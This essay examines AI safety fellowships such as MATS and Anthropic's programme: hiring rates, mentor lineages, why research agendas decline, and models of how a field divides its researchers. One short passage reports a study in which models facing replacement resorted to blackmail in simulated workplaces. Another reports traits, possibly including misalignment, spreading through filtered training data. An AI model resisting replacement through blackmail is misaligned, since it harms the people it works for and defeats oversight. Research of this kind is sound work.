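| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

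If all 123 respondents answered this question, 17% credited a mentor's reference. The true share among alumni could easily be lower, since the survey mostly reached engaged and successful people. MATS doesn't report who received the references, which might have gone to a company, a university or a non-profit.

More MATS alumni named skills than any other single benefit. MATS concludes that they named skills less often than connections and credentials, but this holds only if one adds together the answers about CVs, connections and references, which got 75 mentions in total. Some of those mentions may come from the same people, since the table has 126 answers from at most 123 respondents.

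In its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that most fellows aimed to join a frontier company, but it found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded. The appeal of these jobs makes it more likely that some fellows chose their topics to suit an employer, but it doesn't show that any did.

Mentors also distinguish between the ability to do good research and the chance of getting a job. Rocket and colleagues report that in winter 2023-24, mentors judged that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could produce a paper for a top conference within a year, but only 41% could get an offer from an AI safety team. There may have been too few jobs for everyone who could do the research, or employers may have wanted something that a paper doesn't show.

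### How many fellows go to AI companies

When MATS advertised its ninth programme, it counted more than 200 alumni across companies, government institutes and non-profits, without separating out those at companies. A researcher who built a dataset by hand of 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, estimated in 2025 that about 4.5% of the 647, or around 30 people, worked at frontier companies but not on their safety teams.

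This estimate is rough, because the researcher sorted people quickly and had no formal definition of safety work. It also averages over very different fellowships, including some for policy researchers and journalists. If all 30 had come from MATS, they would be about 14% of its alumni in the dataset. Even so, the estimate suggests that most fellows don't leave safety for other work at these companies. It excludes people hired by the companies' safety teams, so it can't show how often a mentor's recommendation leads to a safety job.

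The dataset also shows that few people move from one fellowship to another. About 15% of the MATS fellows had done another fellowship first, and 7% did one afterwards. Most fellows therefore probably had their work judged next by an employer, a funder or a university, not by another programme's mentor.

### What companies' own fellowships report

A company that runs its own fellowship can offer its fellows jobs directly. In its listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) gives a range of 25% to 50% across earlier cohorts. Anthropic's more recent figure, over 35%, is the share of fellows who joined the company to work on safety. These figures are compatible, since some people turn down offers and the later figure may cover more cohorts.

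The early 40% rate may be based on only four to six people, since Anthropic planned its first cohort for 10 to 15 fellows. The programme has since had more than 200 fellows, so the newer rate is probably a better guide. OpenAI's pilot fellowship runs until February 2027, so it can't have a final rate yet.

Anthropic's rates are high, but they don't show how many people got a job because of the fellowship. Anthropic looks for fellows who would be interested in a full-time job there, and in autumn 2025 it accepted fewer than 2% of applicants. Some fellows would surely have got a job there through an ordinary application. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of what the fellowship added.

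Not all Anthropic fellowships are in safety research any longer, either. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from an engineering school's careers office, lists five tracks for January 2027: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. If Anthropic later published a single hiring rate for all five, it would combine safety researchers with fellows who worked on making models run faster.

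### How many mentors work at AI companies

According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that cohort had 100 mentors. Thirteen of them appear in MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, and all 13 now work at Anthropic, although the stream's name also includes OpenAI. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind led streams of their own. Company researchers therefore made up at least 15% of the mentors. The share could be much higher, because other streams may also have had company mentors.

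Counting mentors may understate the companies' role in choosing projects. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations pitched ideas to the megastream's fellows, and whoever pitched a project became its main mentor. For autumn 2026, MATS named the stream after Anthropic alone, listed 11 mentors and no longer mentioned pitches from other organisations.

The megastream's mentors have similar interests. Ten of the 13 list AI control and monitoring, and 11 list "misalignment science", roughly the study of how and why models go wrong. Only one lists agent foundations. A newcomer who joined mainly to get a job at Anthropic would therefore probably spend the programme on experiments with language models.

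MATS openly connects research to jobs, telling applicants that people from this stream often go on to long-term safety research at places like Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI. It says the work of fellows in its Empirical track is meant for companies' safety teams, as well as governments, evaluation organisations and machine-learning researchers in general.

But not all applicants have followed the jobs. Nearly a third of those who applied for summer 2026 selected the Theory track, which has far fewer obvious openings at companies. This is only weak evidence against a pull towards company work, because applicants could select both Theory and Empirical. A programme could measure the pull better by asking applicants to rank streams twice, the second time as if they were guaranteed two years' salary whatever they worked on. If many fewer applicants ranked control first the second time, job prospects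 were probably part of its appeal.

### Whether lab-legible work neglects the hardest problems

Critics of research on today's models compare it to looking for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. One of them wants every newcomer to hear that such work is easier to make progress on, better funded and more popular than theory, but may be in the wrong place. The same critic says interpretability researchers recognise some of the hardest problems, such as how to understand an AI that thinks in concepts no human has, but keep putting them off.

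Company hiring could make this worse by paying people to work where progress is easiest to see. But the critic objects to most experimental work on current models, including work at universities and non-profits. Companies can be only part of the cause, since quick results also help people publish papers and win grants.

Defenders of experimental work reply that it gives researchers feedback, and that even a simple experiment can produce a result nobody expected. In one such experiment, Anthropic's fellows had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. The effect persisted despite rigorous filtering of the data, and misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. The effect occurred only when both models had started from the same base model.

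The result is a good argument for running experiments that don't fit an existing theory. It doesn't fully answer the critic, because feedback shows whether an experiment worked, not whether it bears on the hardest problems. A field could therefore get excellent feedback on many smaller questions and still neglect those problems.

Another defence is that some research needs the most capable models, which companies control. Valentine's account of Perez's help supports this, but it's a weaker reason for newcomers to seek company mentors than it seems. Anthropic's own fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, with about $15,000 a month for computing. A grant could pay for much the same resources at a university.

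The most persuasive defence is that the danger may come from the systems these companies are building. If so, someone has to develop safeguards that work on those systems and that the companies will adopt. One Anthropic fellow devised a method that uses only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Anthropic made this method a key part of the stricter protections it applies to some of its more capable models.

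Research under company mentors can also produce results that are unflattering to the companies. Fellows put 16 leading models in simulated workplaces where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict between goals, models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

The critic answers that language models aren't minds, so studying them reveals little about the AI that will be really dangerous. This is harder to defend now that companies keep building more capable systems on top of language models. The critic may still be right that some problems will appear only in AI far more capable than people. But a company has less reason to hire people to work on those problems while its current models have urgent ones.

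Work that labs recognise is therefore worth doing, but that doesn't mean companies' hiring needs should decide how many people do it. Newcomers who choose AI control for the job prospects make it more popular without adding evidence that it is important, just as fellows do when they merely defer to a mentor.

### Whether company-funded research draws mainly on itself

If companies recognised only their own kind of research, the papers they fund ought to cite one another unusually often. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, tested this on 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They used the acknowledgements to classify each paper as funded by companies, funded by other sources or unfunded. Their main results cover AI in general from 2018 to 2022, so they only suggest what might happen in safety research.

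Their measure of insularity is a difference between two shares:

insularity = (share of company-funded papers' citations that go to company-funded papers) − (average of that share across the three groups).

For instance, if 14% of company-funded papers' citations went to other company-funded papers, and the average across the groups was 12%, the insularity would be 2 percentage points. Gnewuch and Ruas found 2 points for company-funded papers, which they call moderate. Papers in each of the other two groups favoured their own group more strongly, which doesn't fit the claim in their summary that company-funded research is more insular than unfunded research.

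The study gives better evidence of a reward that might attract newcomers. Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded ones. But the correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. Squaring that gives the share of the variation that funding type accounts for, which is about 2%. (Gnewuch and Ruas give 13.3%, which is the correlation before squaring.)

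The study can't establish how companies affect newcomers in alignment. Researchers cite papers for many reasons, and a newcomer may choose a topic to help get a job long before publishing anything. Gnewuch and Ruas also point out that acknowledgements leave out some company support.

### Two agendas that began outside the companies

AI control began at Redwood, outside the companies, so it is a useful test of whether companies recognise only what they already do. Fabien Roger, who used to work at Redwood, now studies control at Anthropic and mentors fellows there. Ten of the 13 megastream mentors list control among their interests, so a company has clearly taken up an agenda that outsiders developed.

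But control was easy for a company to like. It involves experiments on language models, and it produces safeguards that a company can use without first solving the deeper problem of what goals its models have. If companies favour work they readily recognise, we would expect them to adopt an outside agenda with these advantages. Control's success shows that researchers don't have to start at a company to influence one, but it is little evidence of how a more theoretical agenda would fare.

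Model welfare is a harder test. The field studies whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally, and what their developers should do if so. Kyle Fish co-founded Eleos AI Research, which works on the subject, and now leads model welfare research at Anthropic. The work offers a company no obvious product and could leave it with inconvenient obligations. Anthropic nevertheless includes it in its fellowship, and two of the 13 megastream mentors list it as an interest.

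Welfare therefore counts against the strongest version of the lab-legibility argument, that companies hire only for work that improves their products. But this is one case at one company, and Anthropic might have taken up the subject without Fish.

Roger and Fish were also experienced before they joined Anthropic. Similarly, researchers who changed jobs spread RLHF between companies, and mentors passed the agenda to newcomers only afterwards. Outsiders can also keep teaching after a company takes an interest. MATS lists a Redwood stream for January 2027 and one led by Rosie Campbell of Eleos, although hers is in the track for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

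Control grew partly because of company jobs, but also because MATS deliberately shifted places to it from interpretability in 2024. Some of the fellows who filled those places may still have hoped for a job at a company.

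## Agendas that decline because nobody trains successors

An agenda that few companies hire for depends heavily on its own researchers to teach newcomers. If they stop, the agenda can shrink even though nobody has shown that the research was a mistake.

An agenda declines for lack of successors when people leave it faster than its mentors train replacements, although informed researchers still think the work worthwhile and could get paid to do it. Other kinds of decline look much the same from outside, with fewer papers and fewer streams, so each needs its own test:

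| Cause of decline | Test |
|---|---|
| Too few successors | Would the agenda recover if it gained a mentor and nothing else changed? |
| Refutation | Can former supporters name a result or argument that made them give up? |
| Loss of funding | Do trained researchers want to continue, and would they return if someone paid them? |
| Absorption | Do researchers still work on the same questions under another name? |
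| Departure of the founder | Did the founder move to other work while people who understood the agenda stayed with it? |

One cause of decline can lead to another. If a funder stops paying mentors, the agenda may have too few successors a few years later, so it matters which problem came first.

### How many mentors an agenda needs

Suppose one researcher leaves an agenda each year. Each mentor trains two fellows a year, and a fifth of them stay. If L is the number who leave each year, f the number of fellows per mentor and s the share who stay, the agenda holds its size when the number of mentors is

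M = L / (f × s) = 1 / (2 × 0.2) = 2.5.

In practice that could mean two mentors who teach every year and a third who teaches every other year.

If only the founder can teach the agenda, the founder trains two fellows a year and a fifth of them stay, which adds 0.4 researchers a year. The agenda loses one researcher a year, so a group of 12 would shrink to six in ten years. To keep the group at 12, the founder would have to train five fellows a year or persuade half of the current fellows to stay.

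The decline should slow as the group shrinks, because fewer people remain who could leave. If one researcher in 12 leaves each year and the founder keeps teaching, the group will eventually settle at about five people. Once the founder stops teaching, nobody joins, and the group halves about every eight years.

Relying on one teacher is also risky. If a mentor has a 10% chance of quitting teaching each year, a founder who teaches alone has a 59% chance of still teaching after five years. With three mentors who decide independently, the chance that at least one is still teaching is 93%. Real mentors' decisions are often linked, though, since they may share an employer or lose faith in the agenda for the same reason.

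At these rates, a mentor who teaches for ten years trains 20 fellows, of whom four stay. At least one of those four has to become a mentor to replace the original one, so an agenda can keep many of its fellows and still run out of mentors.

### Agent foundations after MIRI

In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) says it focused on agent foundations from 2013 until 2017, when it turned mainly to more engineering-heavy research. By the end of 2020, Nate Soares had concluded that the newer research had "largely failed". MIRI began scaling back its alignment research around then, and in 2023 it began moving into governance and public communication, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024).

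A small agent foundations team continued until June 2024, when MIRI (2024) announced in its newsletter that the team was leaving. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. That judgement is about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, and leaves open whether the research would succeed with more time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as a separately funded group, but decided against both.

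Abram Demski, who was on the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for over a month and had no grant yet. The decision process had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and then he had to look for jobs and money. He set up a page where readers could pay him directly, and planned to continue much the same research. He wants to know when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve the properties that make it safe, which he also describes as the question of when one intelligence can trust another.

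So agent foundations had at least one experienced researcher who wanted to continue but had nobody to pay him. By the tests above, its founders had dropped it and it had lost its funding, so a lack of successors wasn't the original problem.

MIRI's secrecy may have contributed to one such decline. Demski thinks secret research went more slowly because it got no outside feedback. It must also have been harder to teach, since newcomers who weren't allowed to read it couldn't learn from it.

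It wasn't obvious where the team would go next. One newsletter commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team concluded that an independent group would be healthier than one inside an organisation with little hope for the group's work. However, the researchers hadn't agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. The commenter and another reader thought it better for each of them to follow their own ideas, which is reasonable for research but means that each has to find fellows separately.

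MATS gave Demski one way to train successors. For summer 2026, it offered his fellows an hour alone with him each week and a two-hour group meeting that outside collaborators could join. Demski's stream is not on the list for January 2027, though Richard Ngo's is.

AFFINE, a seminar on the hardest problems in alignment, was also an attempt at a revival. It ran near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026, according to AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*. It had thirty participants, and its mentors included Demski, Ngo and Vanessa Kosoy. In their retrospective, *AFFINE*, the organisers write that there are too few good mentors to pair with newcomers in the usual way, and that such pairing discourages independence anyway. They had participants teach one another instead, using an app to list topics they were willing to explain.

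Participants found it hard to believe that nobody would judge their output. One recalls that halfway through, the organisers called a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop trying to produce visible results. A month later, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. Some of them wanted to work in governance or communication, though, and nobody yet knows how many will do theoretical research. If one in five did, the seminar would have produced six researchers, as many as the lone founder in the example produces in 15 years. The share could be much lower, because a month of talks and whiteboards is probably a weaker start than a research project.

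Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024 under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, according to Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*. So someone trained by a MIRI alumnus is already arranging training for others. His team is also partly relearning how to teach the subject. Its Manifund funding request, *AFFINE event prep*, includes plans to study MIRI's old workshops and John Wentworth's programme at MATS. The organisers hope to run another seminar as early as the end of 2026 and to add a longer fellowship.

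### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's agenda starts from learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data and how quickly. She wants to extend this mathematics into a theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers prove that an AI is aligned. Unlike MIRI's leaders, she hasn't given up on her agenda.

Vanessa Kosoy has looked for successors in many ways. Her author page lists two job advertisements from 2022, one for someone to help explain her ideas and one for a mathematician to work on them. Later that year she offered a prize and a fast track into research at ALTER, where she directs AI research. She published a reading list in 2023 and video lectures in 2024.

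Kosoy also taught at MATS. In *Agent Foundations track in MATS* (2023), she reports that one of her fellows from the winter 2022 cohort had since taken a long-term position on her agenda. Ali Cataltepe, a fellow in the winter 2023-24 cohort, co-wrote a paper with her that MATS lists among that cohort's results. The paper develops a language for building automata (simple models of computation) out of smaller parts, and proves limits on how long some of the resulting machines take to run. Kosoy had posted about a similar language in March 2023, so Cataltepe's problem probably came from her.

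In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) outlined plans for her own programme, in which participants would choose projects from her list and work alone or in groups. She later added that it wouldn't happen that year for lack of funding, and suggested that people who wanted her as a mentor apply to PIBBSS.

Of the three agendas examined here, the one Kosoy founded comes closest to declining for lack of successors. She wants to teach, the course material exists, and at least one fellow has stayed. But the test is whether one more mentor would be enough, and here someone would also have to pay for the teaching. It also isn't clear that the agenda has declined, since it may always have been this small. Kosoy was still publishing in 2025, and her doctoral research at the Technion, an Israeli university, is also her alignment research. Her former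 fellow would be an obvious second teacher, and judging by the arithmetic, a second teacher would probably do more for the agenda's survival than another set of lectures.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is Paul Christiano's proposal to train each AI assistant to imitate a person working with several copies of the previous one. Around 2018 alignment researchers discussed it far more than two similar proposals, debate and recursive reward modelling, as Ngo recalls in *What just happened?*

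Christiano and a few colleagues at OpenAI could have taught the agenda. Evan Hubinger, Christiano's former intern, could have become a successor but turned to deceptive AI instead. Newcomers elsewhere would have had to rely on Christiano's writing, and Ngo calls Christiano's arguments for the idea notoriously opaque.

Yudkowsky also raised a serious objection, with which Ngo broadly agrees, that the proposal hides the hard part of the problem in how the assistants interact. A large team of them might be unsafe even if each one is safe by itself. This doesn't pass the test for refutation, however, because Ngo doesn't describe anyone leaving because of it. In his account, Christiano and the others simply turned to RLHF. Ngo joined OpenAI only in 2021 and is a critic, so Christiano might explain the change differently.

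In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which might also have continued such research, after both of the team's leaders left. OpenAI had launched the team in 2023 to solve the alignment problem within four years. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, had proposed recursive reward modelling. He said the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

Newcomers in 2026 can still work on scalable oversight, the problem that amplification was meant to solve. It is one of the topics in the large stream that Anthropic leads at MATS. Christiano's Alignment Research Center also takes fellows, but they learn its newer research on explaining neural networks. These fellows spend about a quarter of their time working with or learning from researchers other than their mentor, and some have several mentors, so that agenda depends less on a single teacher than Kosoy's does.

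Iterated amplification declined because its founder, Christiano, moved on to other work and its central question became part of scalable oversight. Christiano has many successors, but they continue his later work.

### What happens to a subfield when its leader dies

Losing a leader can also bring new people into a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61.

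Azoulay and colleagues defined a small subfield around each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, using an algorithm to collect other papers on closely related topics. They compared how 3,076 of these subfields changed after the scientist's death with how 31,142 similar subfields changed while their leading scientist was still alive. This comparison removes trends that affected both groups.

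After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the scientist's subfield than they otherwise would have, while outsiders published 8.6% more. Within five years the extra papers made up for the lost ones. The extra papers were also unusually good, at least by citations. The number of outsiders' papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of their least-cited papers didn't increase.

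Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though many were already established elsewhere. The leaders don't seem to have kept these newcomers out deliberately. Only three of the 452 sat on funding panels shortly before they died, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. They also found some evidence that fewer outsiders arrived where the leader's collaborators held influential positions.

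A subfield's questions survived the loss of its leader better than its approach did. The newcomers worked on mainstream topics, but the number of papers citing nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number citing its earlier work didn't increase. By analogy, other researchers might take up Kosoy's questions without her and answer them with quite different mathematics, in which case her agenda would end even though work on the problem continued.

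Alignment theory can't count on outsiders to revive a declining agenda in this way. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty in 2015, so a biological subfield has many potential entrants nearby. An alignment agenda with five researchers would have to attract mathematicians or computer scientists who may never have heard of it. Its leaders may also discourage them. MIRI's leaders said publicly that they left agent foundations because they had lost hope in it, whereas a biologist's death is no evidence about whether the research is promising.

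A rush of newcomers isn't necessarily good for science as a whole, either. The scientists who moved into a dead leader's subfield didn't publish more in total, so they presumably did less work on other topics. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that a dominant leader could help a very young field by giving it shared assumptions and methods. Alignment theory is closer to being such a field than biomedical research was in the 1990s.

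### Whether written work can replace a teacher

Outsiders in biology could enter a subfield without having worked with its leader, so newcomers can evidently learn some of a field's knowledge from papers. Newcomers to interpretability could likewise learn from Neel Nanda's tutorials and software. But they can also run an experiment to see whether an idea works, whereas a student of agent foundations can check a proof and still not know whether the theorem is worth proving.

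Newcomers to theory probably need a mentor most for that judgement. Demski warns in his MATS listing that an excellent mathematician with no grounding in philosophy might struggle to tell which assumptions and theorems are useful. A newcomer can learn from a reading list which theorems its author thinks important, but not what is wrong with a theorem they have just invented.

Kosoy's experience suggests that text isn't enough. She planned her mentorship programme after publishing both the reading list and the lectures, so she presumably thought personal teaching was still needed. Demski has tried something between text and mentorship by holding some of his research calls in public. Newcomers who listen can hear why he abandons an idea, which finished papers usually omit.

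AI may make it easier to learn from written work. *AFFINE* quotes Demski as saying that a recent version of Claude lets him keep making progress in a way he couldn't before. Its organisers expect AI to improve fastest on well-specified problems, leaving people to work out what the right problems are. If so, a model could take a student through Kosoy's proofs long before it could replace her judgement about what to prove next. AI could also let a lone founder do the work of several researchers, so the agenda would produce more results but depend just as much on one person.

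### Whether the decline is a fair verdict

Newcomers who keep choosing other agendas may be right. Agent foundations had more than ten years to show results, and its founders knew its prospects better than almost anyone. When they give up on it, newcomers have a good reason to hesitate.

MIRI's leaders don't seem to regard agent foundations as worthless, though they stopped funding it. When a reader asked why an organisation that wants a pause in AI development would drop research that could be done during the pause, a staff member replied that the leaders had too little hope in the research to keep paying for it, but that it was still good that it existed. In a comment under a fundraising appeal from MIRI (2025), another employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become basic to discussions of agency. Staff have an obvious reason to praise their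 employer's past work, but people don't usually describe a refuted theory this way.

It is even harder to conclude from the decline that newcomers rejected this work, because few of them had the chance to judge it. Kosoy cancelled her programme for lack of money. Demski had plenty of acceptable applicants in summer 2026, so able people do want to learn agent foundations when someone offers to teach it. AFFINE's organisers argue that short programmes push such people towards problems that yield results within months. The organisers are not neutral, but their complaint fits what companies and programmes ask of fellows.

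Newcomers' choices would be more informative if they had learned the agenda first and could afford to stay. A funder could offer every fellow who completes a theory project two years' salary to continue, with no penalty for declining. If most of them still left, that would be a strong argument for letting the agenda shrink. Only one fellow on Kosoy's agenda, from winter 2022, is publicly recorded as having had such an opportunity, and that fellow stayed.

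## Whether lineages narrow the field or keep it stable

A small agenda can end when a single mentor stops teaching, while a large one produces many new mentors. Mentoring could therefore gradually concentrate the field's researchers in fewer agendas. But an unfashionable agenda may also survive only because one mentor keeps training people in it.

### The two arguments

The argument that lineages narrow the field has four premises:

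1. Programmes can offer places only where they have mentors, so an agenda with more mentors trains more fellows.
2. Many of those fellows stay on the agenda.
3. Some of those who stay become mentors, which gives the agenda more places later.
4. Places, jobs and grants are limited, so large agendas grow at the expense of small ones.

If all of this holds, a field could end up with two or three agendas because they started early, whether or not they were the best.

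The argument that lineages keep the field stable has three premises:

1. Hard problems need years of continuous work before anyone can tell whether an approach is succeeding.
2. The interests of newcomers and funders change faster than that.
3. A mentor who trains successors keeps people working on an agenda while it is out of favour.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) defends stubborn minorities with an example of this kind of persistence from geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

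Ideas go in and out of fashion in alignment research. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, Gillen, a former MATS fellow, explains how he came to hold a view about advanced AI that he now rejects. He blames "ambient memes of the time" and trying too hard to learn from whichever technology was performing best. He now thinks that any AI with useful superhuman abilities must be choosing actions for their outcomes. A mentor with a settled agenda might have protected him from the fashionable view or taught it to him.

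### What the arguments depend on

A large agenda's head start doesn't by itself increase its share of the field. Suppose 70 researchers work on a large agenda and 30 on a small one, and programmes then train another 100 people, all of whom remain in the field:

| How programmes divide the places | What fellows do afterwards | Large agenda's new share |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | All stay | 70% |
| 80 to 20 | All stay | 75% |
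| 50 to 50 | All stay | 60% |
| 70 to 30 | Half stay, and the rest choose an agenda by tossing a coin | 65% |
| 70 to 30 | Half stay, and the rest join the large agenda | 77.5% |

If programmes hand out places in proportion to the number of researchers already in each agenda and everyone stays, the large agenda grows but its share doesn't. The field could narrow if programmes gave large agendas more than their proportional share of places, or if fellows in large agendas were more likely to stay because those agendas lead to more jobs. Suppose 70 researchers work on a large agenda and 30 on a small one, and 100 fellows join in the same proportion. If 60% of the large agenda's fellows and 30% of the small one's stayed, and the other fellows left the field, the large agenda's share would rise from 70% to 74%.

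It is hard to say whether persistence is good for variety because, as the last two rows show, the effect depends on where fellows go when they leave their mentor's agenda. Their leaving makes the field more even if they scatter at random, but less even if they all follow the fashion. In the latter case, a small agenda's best protection is a mentor whose fellows stay.

MATS has had opposing effects by moving places away from interpretability while giving few fellows to each governance and agency mentor. Nobody has measured persistence by agenda, so the net effect on the field is unknown.

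Allocating places proportionally doesn't protect a small agenda from losing all its fellows by chance, either. If each fellow independently has a one-in-five chance of staying, an agenda with three fellows has a 51% chance that none of them stays. With 30 fellows, that chance is about 0.1%.

### Uniform lineages in a varied field

Agreement within a lineage doesn't show that the whole field agrees. For example, 100 researchers could be split into four lineages of 25. In a divided field, everyone in a lineage works on the same agenda, and each lineage has a different one. In a mixed field, every lineage has 22 people on AI control and one on each of three other agendas.

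Mentors who choose fellows like themselves can keep a field varied, as long as the mentors differ from one another. Two people picked at random from the divided field work on different agendas 76% of the time, compared with only 22% in the mixed field. The mixed field would still feel more open-minded day to day, because two researchers from the same lineage work on different agendas 23% of the time there and never do in the divided field.

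How separate alignment's lineages really are is open to doubt. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in an online publication about AI, argues that safety research has gathered in a few small clusters instead of spreading its bets. Many researchers live in the same few cities, share friends and rely on the same donors. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has granted more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

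Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar account of mechanistic interpretability. He called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, mentors were passing on a preference that came from elsewhere, and newcomers would have encountered it whoever taught them. However, Transformer's reporting relies on interviews and examples, not on a count of how many researchers work on each agenda. Nanda's change of agenda also shows that the surge didn't stop everyone from changing direction.

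A field can also have many agendas that all leave the same gap, which a count of agendas would miss. *PSA*, a forum post, argues that little AI safety research unarguably tries to work out how to align a superintelligence, and that most of the research serves this aim only indirectly. Its two authors, neither of whom works on alignment, admit that the boundary is debatable.

### How a field should divide its researchers

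If one agenda is more promising than another, it may seem obvious that everyone should work on it. Kitcher used a simple model to show why this is often a mistake. A community of N scientists wants to solve a problem as soon as possible and has two methods. Each method has a ceiling, p, which is its chance of success with unlimited workers. With n workers, its chance is

p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. The first workers make the most difference, and later ones add less and less. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that at most one method will work. The community then has the best chance if the number of people using the better method is

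n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where p₁ is the better method's ceiling and p₂ is the other's.

With 100 researchers, k = 0.05, and ceilings of 50% and 30%, the best division is 55 people on the better method and 45 on the worse one, which gives a 74% chance that somebody solves the problem. If all 100 choose the better method, the chance is only 50%, because most of them add almost nothing. With ten researchers, the best division is to have everyone on the better method. A field should therefore spread out more as it grows, which suggests that alignment can support more variety now than when it had a few dozen researchers.

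If scientists each choose the method most likely to work, they will all choose the same one. Kitcher points out that ambition could divide them more sensibly. If everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize, some will prefer the less crowded method. In the example, they split 66 to 34, and the chance of success is 73%, almost as high as under the best division. Rivalry between lineages could have the same benefit.

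Some methods make little progress until they have enough workers. A researcher who moves to such a method alone achieves little, so nobody moves, even when the community would gain if ten people went together. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can solve this problem by moving their whole group at once. A mentor can do the same by assigning a neglected agenda to a full stream of fellows, even if few would have chosen it themselves. But a mentor can also use that authority to move all the fellows to an already crowded agenda.

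Kitcher's model fits alignment loosely, because nobody knows each agenda's ceiling and the agendas aren't always rivals. For example, a company might use interpretability to look for hidden goals in an AI model, and control to contain it if the search fails. But Kitcher's main reason for spreading researchers across agendas still applies, because the hundredth person on one agenda will probably add less than the fifth person on another.

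### Why hearing less can sometimes help

In Kitcher's model, scientists know how promising each method is. In Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, they have to learn this from their own results and those of their contacts, so unlucky results can lead them to give up on a good method.

Zollman begins with four medical researchers who can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one, which is in fact better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the two who favour the new treatment try it, and both get slightly discouraging results. Each result would occur 40% of the time if the new treatment were better and 60% of the time if it were worse.

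When all four share their results, the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls from 66% to 46%, and everyone else's is lower. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so the group never discovers the mistake. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 56% and she would have run another experiment. Two discouraging results in a row happen 16% of the time.

Zollman then ran 10,000 computer simulations for each of several patterns of communication. Groups were most likely to settle on the better treatment when each researcher heard from only two neighbours, and least likely when everyone heard from everyone. But the well-connected groups were much faster, and a small gain in reliability sometimes required a lot more time.

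Something similar happened in medicine. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. His study persuaded most researchers to abandon the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. When a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics, apparently with success, the authorities fined him. The idea remained neglected until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980. They later won a Nobel Prize.

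Alignment lineages may keep the field from abandoning an agenda because of misleading results. When Neel Nanda's team reported its disappointing year with sparse autoencoders, the whole field could read about it at once. If the results were unrepresentative, researchers who mostly listened to a different mentor would be more likely to keep working on sparse autoencoders long enough to find out.

The benefit of limited communication is easy to exaggerate. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran Zollman's simulations with other settings. In Zollman's version, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%. With the better option's rate at 51%, sparse groups of six were only about two percentage points more likely to choose correctly. At 53% and above, the advantage practically disappeared and sparse groups were just slower.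 Limited communication helped only when a problem was hard, meaning that there were few researchers, little data in each round and a small difference between the options.

Many alignment questions look hard in this sense. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that a real community usually can't tell which situation it is in, and they advise against reducing communication based on such models. In a review of this research, Zollman (2025) likewise concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

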